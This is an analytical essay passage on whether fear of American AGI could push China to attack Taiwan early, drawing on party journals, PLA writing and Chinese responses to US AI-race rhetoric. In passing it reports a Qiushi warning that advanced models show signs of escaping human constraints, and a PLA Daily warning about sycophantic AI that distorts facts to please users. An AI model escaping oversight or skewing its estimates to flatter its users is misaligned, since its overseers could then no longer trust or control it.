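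Four months later, on November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an article on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

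jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27, which suggests that its editors were comfortable with it.

Some Chinese readers take the phrase, *zhìnéng bàofā*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But Qing Yuan also writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continually evolving by themselves, which favors the stronger meaning. Still, the warning is one sentence in a long article that doesn't use the term for AGI or suggest a date. Qing Yuan recommends starting with uncontroversial cooperation on things like climate warnings and disaster relief, and letting trust build from there. That would be a very slow response to a breakthrough expected within a year or two.

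Other party publications have printed calmer views. Three days earlier, *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper, ran an essay by Zhang Min, a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, who argues that AI's apparent autonomy depends on goals and algorithms that people provide, and that AI has "syntax" but no "semantics". Both views appeared in the same week, so neither looks like a settled party line.

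Even if Xi fully shared Qing Yuan's fear, its effect on his decision about Taiwan would be unclear. He might doubt that the United States could control an AGI well enough to benefit from it, which would reduce his fear of an American lead. He might also want American projects stopped, because an AI that escaped in California would endanger China too. Qing Yuan describes such dangers as beyond any one country's power to manage, which is an argument for an agreement with Washington, and war would make that agreement much harder to reach.

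### Is China racing to build AGI?

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the idea of a race "powerful, yet misleading", because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. In early 2025, ChinaTalk similarly judged that the sceptic had the stronger case overall, since there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon and no national project to build it.

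Even large Chinese spending programs looked modest beside American ones. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support over five years, about $28 billion a year, for AI as well as robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Stargate, an American data-center project, had a planned budget of about $100 billion a year.

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI has been part of Chinese strategy since 2017. That year a State Council plan included research on mathematical models and theory for *tōngyòng* AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter AI's unexplored territory. Local governments then took up the term:

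- The city of Beijing backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and in 2023 published measures to pool compute and explore new routes to AGI.
- Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan, and Inner Mongolia held an AGI competition with more than 120 companies.
- Shanghai divided AGI into subfields in April 2025, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

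Johnson thinks Beijing treats research on advanced AI and the spread of useful applications as two parts of one strategy. Applications bring growth and public support, and research could give China its own AGI.

Johnson argues persuasively that some Chinese institutions have aimed for AGI for years, and its appearance in the Five-Year Plan six months later strengthened his case. His argument about the top leadership is less persuasive, because much of it depends on reading phrases such as "new-generation AI" and "general large models" as references to AGI or steps toward it. He reads the AI+ plan as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, though the plan doesn't use the term. He also treats Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is certain as evidence of what the party-state believes, but Wu runs a company that sells AI.

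CNAS compared four interpretations of China's approach and concluded in August 2026 that a "messy" mix of all four fitted best. It judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but had not become the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. This view fits the texts better than either of the stronger positions, because the leadership has gone from barely using the term to including it in a five-year plan, but still emphasises applications as it did before.

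Whether China is racing to build AGI matters less for Taiwan than it first appears. A government that funds AGI development presumably thinks it has some chance of building AGI, or of copying it soon after someone else does. So if Johnson is right, Beijing has chosen to try to catch up, which is the main alternative to an early attack. The argument that Beijing would attack early requires leaders who care about AGI and have also concluded that catching up won't work.

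### What the laboratories and advisers believe

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

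Chan found in February 2026 that Chinese technology leaders, even those enthusiastic about AGI, did not offer the very short timelines common in the United States. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned that AI could take over human work over the next 10 to 20 years. Some companies have since become bolder. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Z.AI (then usually called Zhipu) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously.

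ChinaTalk's article on self-improvement finds that many Chinese scientists do not expect the fast, software-only explosion in AI capabilities that many people in Silicon Valley expect. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring approaches that give AI a body, as alternatives to relying on large models alone. If Xi's advisers think AGI will have to learn from the physical world, they may expect China's factories and robots to count for more than an American advantage in chips, which would make them less afraid of losing the AI race.

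These ideas could reach the leadership in several ways. Scientists lecture the Politburo, as Zheng did in 2025. Company founders also meet leaders. Liang met both Xi and Li Qiang in early 2025, and MiniMax's founder met Li a year later. Scientists and founders also write in party newspapers. Gao Wen, who heads a state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. In August 2026 Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, wrote in *Guangming Daily* that AGI was the commanding height of future industry.

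The evidence that these meetings and articles happened is much stronger than the evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Liang's meeting with Li Qiang reportedly concerned the government's annual work report. In the finished report, the government promised wide use of large models and AI-equipped phones and computers, and repeated the AI+ initiative from the year before. The report did not announce a national AGI project, so if Liang argued for one, he did not persuade the government to include it.

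Scholars also take ideas from leaders, so when a scholar's language matches Xi's, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. In August 2026 a party journal used Xi's question about thinking machines as the title of an essay by Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's school of international studies. Tang writes that AI already surpasses the best human minds in logical rigor and range of data but still lacks insight, and expects machines to replace ordinary mental work. In November, Qing Yuan used the same phrase about machines beginning to think.

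### Three different beliefs

People who disagree about how seriously Beijing takes AI often conflate three beliefs it might hold: that AI matters greatly, that AGI is near, and that the United States will keep a lasting lead. Chinese leaders' statements and party documents provide much more evidence for some of these beliefs than for others.

Chinese leaders clearly think AI matters greatly. Xi has led two Politburo sessions on it, and the Five-Year Plan builds much of its industrial policy around it. But this belief is as consistent with waiting as with attacking Taiwan. Most governments also thought electricity mattered greatly, and that gave them no reason to go to war before a rival could electrify.

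The evidence that Chinese leaders think AGI is near is weak, though stronger than it was a year ago. The Five-Year Plan supports long-term exploration, and Xi's remark about explosive growth is ambiguous. Only the *Qiushi* article treats rapidly self-improving AI as a serious possibility, but Qing Yuan's rank is unknown, and the name may not belong to a real person. Officials drafted the Five-Year Plan before most of the progress that made the AI Futures Project shorten its forecasts, so the plan can't show what Xi thinks about AGI in December 2026.

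The texts give the least support to the belief in a lasting American lead. Xi and Tang Jie both admit that China is behind in order to call for greater effort, which would make little sense if they thought the gap was permanent. Most of the writers expect China to close it. In a September 2026 essay on AI governance, Zhou Li wrote that the gap in the most advanced AI was still narrowing. Zhou also reported a common view in the industry that electricity had replaced chips as the main limit on computing, a change that would favor China.

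At a conference of AI leaders at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that once someone proves a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Yang Qiang, another speaker, compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before China took the lead in consumer applications. Chan concludes that people in China generally don't see AGI as a race in which the first country to reach it wins everything.

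This optimism may not last. Zhou wrote before Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers in November, and Yao spoke before the year's largest advances in mathematics and automated research. People who work in Chinese AI also have reasons to sound confident in public.

The argument that Beijing would act early depends on both the second and third beliefs, because an American lead that was brief or still far off would give it no reason to hurry. The third belief is harder to find in the texts, and most of the debate over whether China is "racing" ignores it.

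However, Xi would not need to be certain of either. In the earlier worked example, China did better by attacking if it saw more than about a 37% chance of losing both its military option and the status quo the next year. A plan written for the most likely future could leave out a danger that its authors thought had a 40% chance of happening. The documents are therefore better evidence of what Chinese leaders expect than of the risks that worry them.

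### What public texts could hide

If Chinese leaders feared American AGI, they would have good reasons to hide it. Admitting the fear would make China look weak, frighten investors and perhaps convince Washington that its export controls were working. ChinaTalk's believer similarly suggests that official promises not to compete recklessly could be an attempt to avoid alarming the Americans.

Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding a crash program to build AGI, partly because it lets company founders and local governments talk about AGI so freely. That is a reasonable argument against a secret national project, which would need thousands of engineers and a large share of the country's chips. It is much weaker as an argument about a decision on Taiwan, because Xi and a few generals could come to fear American AGI, and start a war sooner as a result, without telling the industry ministry.

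One commenter on the ChinaTalk debate, who had taken part in unofficial talks on AI, had met more AGI sceptics than believers. But people who attend such talks may not know what Xi thinks, and may be careful about what they tell foreigners.

Actions are harder to fake than words. Chan proposed three signs that Beijing had begun racing to AGI, and found none of them in February 2026:

| Sign | Position in February 2026 | Evidence since then |
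|---|---|---|
| Importing as many American AI chips as possible | Beijing balanced imports against support for Chinese chipmakers | Regulators have considered making companies rely less on foreign chip factories |
| Centralizing compute | The state had not taken over data centers from Alibaba or Tencent | The Five-Year Plan proposes exploring very large computing clusters, but also sharing existing chips more efficiently |
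| Closing off the best models | Leading companies still released open versions | In July regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access, while Xi still supported open models |

The last sign has changed the most, but it is hard to interpret. Arcesati thinks limits on foreign access could reflect worry about dangerous models or a wish to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

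All three signs would also show only that Beijing wanted to build AGI quickly. If it had given up on catching up, Party texts might stop describing the gap with the United States as one that effort can close. The Politburo might invite a scientist who works on self-improving AI to give its next lecture, and leaders might use the annual work report to tell ministries to prepare for a foreign breakthrough by a particular year. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. A stronger sign would be an intelligence report, like the one Burns disclosed about 2027, that Xi had given the PLA a new deadline and cited American AI as the reason.

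## What Chinese military writing says about AI

Chinese officers and military academics have published thousands of articles on AI in war. Most deal with practical matters such as finding targets, coordinating drones and helping commanders make decisions. Few of the articles that researchers have studied discuss AGI. The articles are fairly good evidence of whether the PLA expects its chances in a war to improve, but much weaker evidence of what Xi would do about it.

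### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and operations. PLA doctrine treats it as the result of three overlapping kinds of modernization. Mechanization supplies modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, informatization connects them and turns what they observe into data, and intelligentization uses AI to interpret the data and act on it faster. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and China's 2019 defense white paper noted the growing emphasis on it. But according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), as of 2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight such a war.

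The PLA's closest thing to a theory of victory is "system destruction warfare", which means paralyzing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA wants AI to help find those weak points. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, and identified four main uses for AI: battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence what an enemy's leaders, soldiers and public believe.

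Officers in an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which would direct a war over Taiwan, have described how software might match weapons to targets. Commanders would issue a live list of targets without deciding in advance which weapons to use. The software would then compare the available weapons, assign one to each target and coordinate the strikes, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

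*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) quotes that article in a review of more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The review found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and training, but only concepts for faster targeting and cooperating drones. State television has since reported that military researchers tested software that lets one person control more than 200 drones, but a test is still far from using such a swarm against an enemy that jams its signals.

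### Modernization dates

The PLA has three target dates, and AI has a different place in each:

| Date | Aim | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The PLA's centenary goal, and the readiness date for Taiwan | The PLA should combine mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
| 2035 | Basically complete military modernization | One part of general modernization |
| Mid-century | A "world-class" military that equals or surpasses that of the United States | Intelligentization is the last step in the sequence Xi set out in 2020 |

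The EurAsian Times (2026) also links 2027 to intelligentization, but the PLA could reach that goal by starting to integrate AI, long before AI had transformed how it fights. The mid-century aim depends much more on AI. On July 30, 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). His use of "gradually" would be odd if he thought American AI would decide the matter within two years.

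### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchasing documents are better evidence than theory, because the PLA has to pay for what it asks for. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, used a language model to translate them, and read a large share themselves. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, which would help China keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away, more than twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. Others concerned deepfakes or software to predict political unrest from news and social media.

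Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They don't know which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them, and their collection leaves out classified purchases. Still, an army running this many short experiments probably expects to be better equipped in a few years.

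The requests seem aimed at companies that had not worked with the military before, but most of the top contract winners are still older suppliers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick and his co-authors work, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organizations, and 11 of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties.

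The PLA also uses commercial Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of such documents over about six months. Using commercial models supports the argument for waiting, since the PLA can benefit from each improvement in Chinese commercial AI without developing it itself. It also exposes the PLA to American export controls. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced American-designed chips, and at least seven university laboratories that support the military have tried to get Nvidia chips, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site.

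### What PLA authors doubt

Bresnick's 2024 study is the best evidence of how Chinese defense experts rate their own side. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Most authors thought the United States led in military AI, but they also tended to think that AI gave China a rare chance to overtake it.

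The most basic worry in Chinese military writing about AI was data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few combat records for training AI, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. The PLA can ease some of these problems over time by digitizing its records and generating artificial data. But the United States gathers new combat data whenever it fights, so another decade without a war could leave China further behind in combat data.

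Some Chinese military writers doubted that commanders could trust AI. A system that can't explain its recommendations is hard to check in battle, and one trained on too little data may fail when conditions change. Other articles described problems with sensors, communications and testing. Few articles discussed the need for Chinese-made chips, but nearly all of the articles were published before the United States imposed sweeping chip export controls in October 2022.

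PLA leaders also doubt their own officers, and use the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI advice partly to make up for these weaknesses. That may not work, because a weak officer is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. An article in PLA Daily compared AI to a violin: "what really matters is the skill of the player". Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may keep it from using such tools well.

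The PLA's official position is that commanders must stay in charge. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports keyword searches of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Those that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 to 153, or from about 5% of the AI coverage to 6%, so this message has kept pace with the growing coverage of AI.

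### A general's warning about AGI

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily on January 21, 2025, is the main exception to the PLA's focus on practical AI. Rong and Hu use the English abbreviation "AGI", so they clearly mean human-level AI and not general-purpose software. Both worked at China's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng had been a major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so his views carry more weight than an ordinary contributor's.

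Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science itself and give autonomous weapons an advantage in attack, rather than merely improve existing weapons. If attacking becomes easier than defending, they argue, "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first", which makes war more likely. A much weaker side might have no chance to act. AGI might prevent some wars by improving intelligence, but it could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. Rong and Hu conclude that China must learn to work with AGI and guard against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike".

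This is the closest any known PLA text comes to the fear behind the early-action argument. But Rong and Hu describe a world in which armies already have AGI. They don't recommend attacking a country before it gets AGI, and they don't mention Taiwan. A reader could infer that China should attack early, since a country that expects its rival to strike first with AGI has reason to act beforehand. They could just as well conclude that China should hurry to build AGI itself.

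Rong and Hu also give no date. In an afterword, a PLA Daily editor suggests patience, noting that people who think they have come 90% of the way to advanced AI often discover they have barely passed 10%. So the one prominent PLA article that presents AGI as decisive doesn't suggest that it is near. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when military writing turned to procurement, command networks and uses of DeepSeek.

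More recent articles seem to follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* about using big data and algorithms to produce battle plans, InternetUA reported. On November 17 PLA Daily ran an article on how intelligent technology could help put military theory into practice. Neither article's subject suggests the PLA expected a rival to gain a war-winning AI within months.

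### Lessons from the war on Iran

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, gave the PLA its best look yet at how the United States uses AI in a large war. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, PLA Daily said in April that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster. The newspaper described the war as the first in which a military had used AI throughout the cycle of operations.

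Chinese researchers paid particular attention to the Maven Smart System, the American software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) summarizes what several of them wrote. Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Science argued that the Iran war had accelerated a shift from sequential, human-led attacks to AI-enabled networks of sensors and weapons. Kuang Lasheng, also at the academy, emphasized that years of earlier spying, mapping of people's routines and rehearsal had given American AI the data it needed. He warned that even a powerful algorithm is of little use with unreliable or outdated information.

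Kuang's explanation makes the American advantage look less sudden. If success depended on years of preparation, installing a smarter model would not alone make the United States much better at defending Taiwan. But China would need equally careful preparation before an invasion, and the United States has been watching the Taiwan Strait for decades.

Other lessons were more encouraging for Beijing. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, from the same academy, noted that Iran's cheap drones had used up much more expensive interceptors, and China can build cheap drones in huge numbers. Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the National Defense University listed data centers, ports, pipelines and power plants among the targets whose loss would weaken an enemy's forces. They were discussing how to disrupt an enemy during a war, not how to delay a rival's AGI.

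Breaking Defense concludes that the war mostly confirmed what PLA researchers already believed and gave them a stronger case for continuing on the same path. If the war had shocked them, they might have reacted differently, for example by calling for China to act before the gap grew. In early April, the consultancy Wikistrat (2026) surveyed ten specialists on China and the PLA, and almost all of them said the war had not made a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely. The panel was small and made up of outsiders, but the published Chinese articles suggest the same thing.

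### A reason to wait or to hurry?

Most of this writing gives China a reason to wait. Chinese military writers think the PLA is behind, expect AI to help it catch up, and describe problems that will take years to solve. A military in that position would normally rather fight later.

The main complication is that the American lead might grow before it shrinks. On the Lawfare podcast, Bresnick said that Chinese experts worried the lead might be widening, but hoped to leapfrog the United States in the medium to long term. If both happen, China would do best to avoid a war until then, as in the IISS scenarios described earlier. Attacking soon would mean relying on the data, sensors and officers that PLA authors complain about. Waiting is more attractive as long as the PLA still believes it will eventually catch up.

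Fear of a first strike could also prompt hasty action. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could make preemptive strikes more common. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI in the later articles they reviewed. The difference probably reflects the sources rather than a drop in the PLA's concern. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would pick out authors who write about such dangers. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals, which are more likely to cover tracking a ship or steering a drone. Wang and colleagues also note that the PLA may confine sensitive subjects to classified journals.

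### From military journals to Xi's decision

Bresnick does not claim that the writers he cites influence the PLA, let alone Xi. Many have no access to secret programs, and those who do can't write about them. PLA Daily has more authority because it belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads. Lim treats its articles as evidence of positions that the military has repeatedly approved, not of what officers privately think.

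Authors also have an incentive to say that the PLA is behind but can catch up, because that supports a bigger research budget and fits Xi's goal of a world-class military. An officer who wrote that catching up was impossible would contradict that goal and probably not get the article published. So the lack of despair in these journals is weak evidence that nobody in the PLA feels it. Authors' complaints about data and officers are more believable, because complaining carries some professional risk.

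Before deciding on a war, Xi would want to know how likely the PLA is to win now and how that is likely to change. Chinese military writing suggests modest confidence in the PLA's chances now and more confidence in its chances later. It gives almost no evidence of when Xi expects American AGI or how much risk he would accept for Taiwan. His generals might also give him a more optimistic estimate in private than their colleagues publish, particularly after purges that have removed most of his senior commanders.

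AI could make that problem worse. In June 2026 PLA Daily called AI models that distort facts to suit their users' biases a "severe threat" (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). In the earlier worked example, a modest overestimate of China's chances was enough to make an invasion look worthwhile. A planning system that skewed its estimates toward what Xi hoped for could produce that overestimate even if the real balance of forces had not changed and no one had built AGI.

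## How American talk of AI dominance is read in Beijing

American politicians and AI executives often say that the United States must win the AI race. Such talk might frighten Chinese leaders into acting early, or it might persuade them to be careful. A 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis on the security dilemma gives the standard account of how this kind of fear develops. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the second state responds in kind, even if neither wants a war.

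Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because a state that only wants to be safe then has to behave like an aggressor. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, since the same model can plan deliveries or missile strikes. Experts disagree about whether AI will favor attackers. In Taiwan's case, Beijing would see even a militarily defensive weapon, such as one that can only sink ships in the Taiwan Strait, as a threat, because it could allow the island to separate for good.

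Jervis also contrasted two routes to war. In a spiral, each side mistakes the other's fear for aggression, so threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. Europe before 1914 is the usual example. When deterrence fails, an aggressor attacks because the defender looks weak or unwilling to fight, so reassurance makes matters worse. The usual example is Hitler's expansion in the 1930s. China doesn't fit either case neatly, because it wants to change Taiwan's status, but fear of American AI could still affect when it acts.

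### From an essay to a presidential slogan

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise partly because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in a 2024 essay. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, and thought such a lead could even overcome nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest cite him as a source of the idea that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning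 the Race", which opened with Trump's statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative.

Anthropic has been the most outspoken AI company on China. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a paper that democracies had to lead in AI, and that their main task was to avoid squandering their existing advantage.

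The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, limiting the pace of progress across democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. But Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead over China while it slowed down. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

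Amodei wanted a bigger lead partly to allow more caution. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centers (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he thought AI would matter most to geopolitics. In November, he repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He supported working with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

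Jacob Stokes's August report for CNAS went further. Besides rehearsing how to stop a Chinese AGI, it recommended that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got there first. It included military strikes on Chinese data centers among the extreme options to study, along with the risk that they would start a general war. The German technology site WinFuture ran a much less qualified headline, which begins "crazy proposal" and goes on to say that the United States should bomb the data centers (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that attacking data centers over what they might do in the future would be extremely reckless.

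A think tank's contingency plan for using force to keep a lead in AI is more alarming than a slogan about winning, even though it isn't government policy. Chinese planners could reasonably ask whether the Pentagon was already studying the same options in secret.

### Containment or salesmanship?

Amodei's essay of September 12 drew an unusually full Chinese response, partly because it appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in the United States. On September 13, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Asked about the essay on September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

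Most of the replies treated the essay as another attempt at containment. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and said its true aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That month the commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry, after American agencies said Chinese developers had maliciously copied the abilities of American models.

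Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, gave a more careful version of this view to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xin thought containing China was crowding out work on safety because Americans feared that slowing down would let China catch up faster. Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. This account is close to Jervis's spiral because American anxiety produces policies that China sees as hostile, although Xin didn't say that this could lead to war.

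Others saw a commercial motive. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei. Liu said that companies gain by making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure" and investors value them more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. In June, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had given a similar explanation of the company's May paper in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

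If Xi's advisers agree with Liu, they will discount American claims about AGI along with the rest of the pitch. If they agree with the Global Times editorial, they will expect more pressure from Washington, but China has lived with chip controls since 2022 and has responded mainly by trying to make its own chips. Xi would have reason to attack Taiwan sooner only if he believed the American claim that a lead in AI would soon become military dominance. None of these Chinese officials and scholars endorsed that claim.

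Chinese officials can reject the American account of the race and still take AI's dangers seriously. According to Castillo and Chan, the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

The most fearful reply came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal post in which Liu imagines a future where a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has weak versions. Liu especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expects AI to match or surpass Liu's own specialized programming within a year, but keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same systems anyway. This is a small security dilemma, since people who dislike the race join it because they don't trust the others to stop. Liu's solution is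 to make advanced AI open and cheap, which is a reason to build more AI rather than to attack anyone.

### Who connects the talk with Taiwan

None of the Chinese officials and scholars quoted in these replies mentioned Taiwan. The people who have linked American AI dominance to Taiwan mostly write for Western readers. Bauschard, an American who writes about AI and education, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

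The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, likewise argues that progress by American companies that rely on TSMC chips could prompt action against Taiwan that Beijing "would not otherwise have considered". But it adds that Chinese officials, though aware of American talk about a decisive strategic advantage, had probably not thought through the implications. The replies of September 2026 give no public sign that they had since done so.

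That silence is only modest evidence, because Global Times writes partly for foreigners and a government considering a war over AI would be unlikely to say so in a newspaper. Still, state media routinely accuse the United States of using Taiwan to contain China. If officials saw AI dominance as part of the same plan, they could have said so without revealing any secret.

Beijing is probably not much reassured that Amodei runs a private company. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The events of late 2026 could strengthen that habit. In September Amodei asked Washington to restrict China's remote use of foreign data centers, and in November it did. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule, but a suspicious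 official in Beijing could easily assume that the company and the government were working together.

### Strength now and strength later

Some Americans would answer that Beijing ought to be worried, because wars start when an aggressor doubts the other side's strength, and plain talk about American power keeps the peace. China's restraint when it was weaker gives this view some support. So does the earlier worked example, in which an invasion had a 50% chance of success and was worth 2 to China. If better defenses lowered that chance below 33%, invading would be worth less than 0.3, and China would hold off even if it expected to lose the status quo completely the following year.

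But defenses have this effect only if they exist when China is deciding whether to attack. American talk of AI dominance is mostly about strength the United States expects to have later. A prediction that it will pull far ahead in three to five years does not lower China's chance of success today, but gives Beijing reason to expect a lower chance in the future. In the theory of preventive war, that is the most dangerous message to send. Delivering mines and missiles to Taiwan would deter an attack much more directly, yet Trump has been holding back a large arms package while promising to win the AI race.

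The slogans are also too vague to deter. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and whether the advantage would survive the next model release. A Chinese general deciding whether to send a fleet across the strait would want to know whether American software could find and sink it, and he could learn very little about that from a high benchmark score.

Beijing can also judge American intentions by Washington's chip export policy. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Trump administration later moved toward allowing sales of the more powerful H200, while still talking about dominance. A government determined to cripple Chinese AI would not have done that, so the move is good evidence that the talk exaggerates American policy. That evidence became weaker in November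 2026, when Washington restricted China's access to chips abroad. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that American policy changes too often to rely on, which is a better reason to make their own chips than to start a war.

Chip exports probably matter more than slogans because they affect how far behind China is, but they are weaker evidence of what the United States would do with a lead. An administration might sell chips only because Nvidia wants the revenue, and the next president could stop the sales. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raises a question from Beijing's perspective: what would cooperation look like if Washington wants help with the safety of advanced AI while restricting the chips China needs to build it?

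### Three summits and a new name for AI

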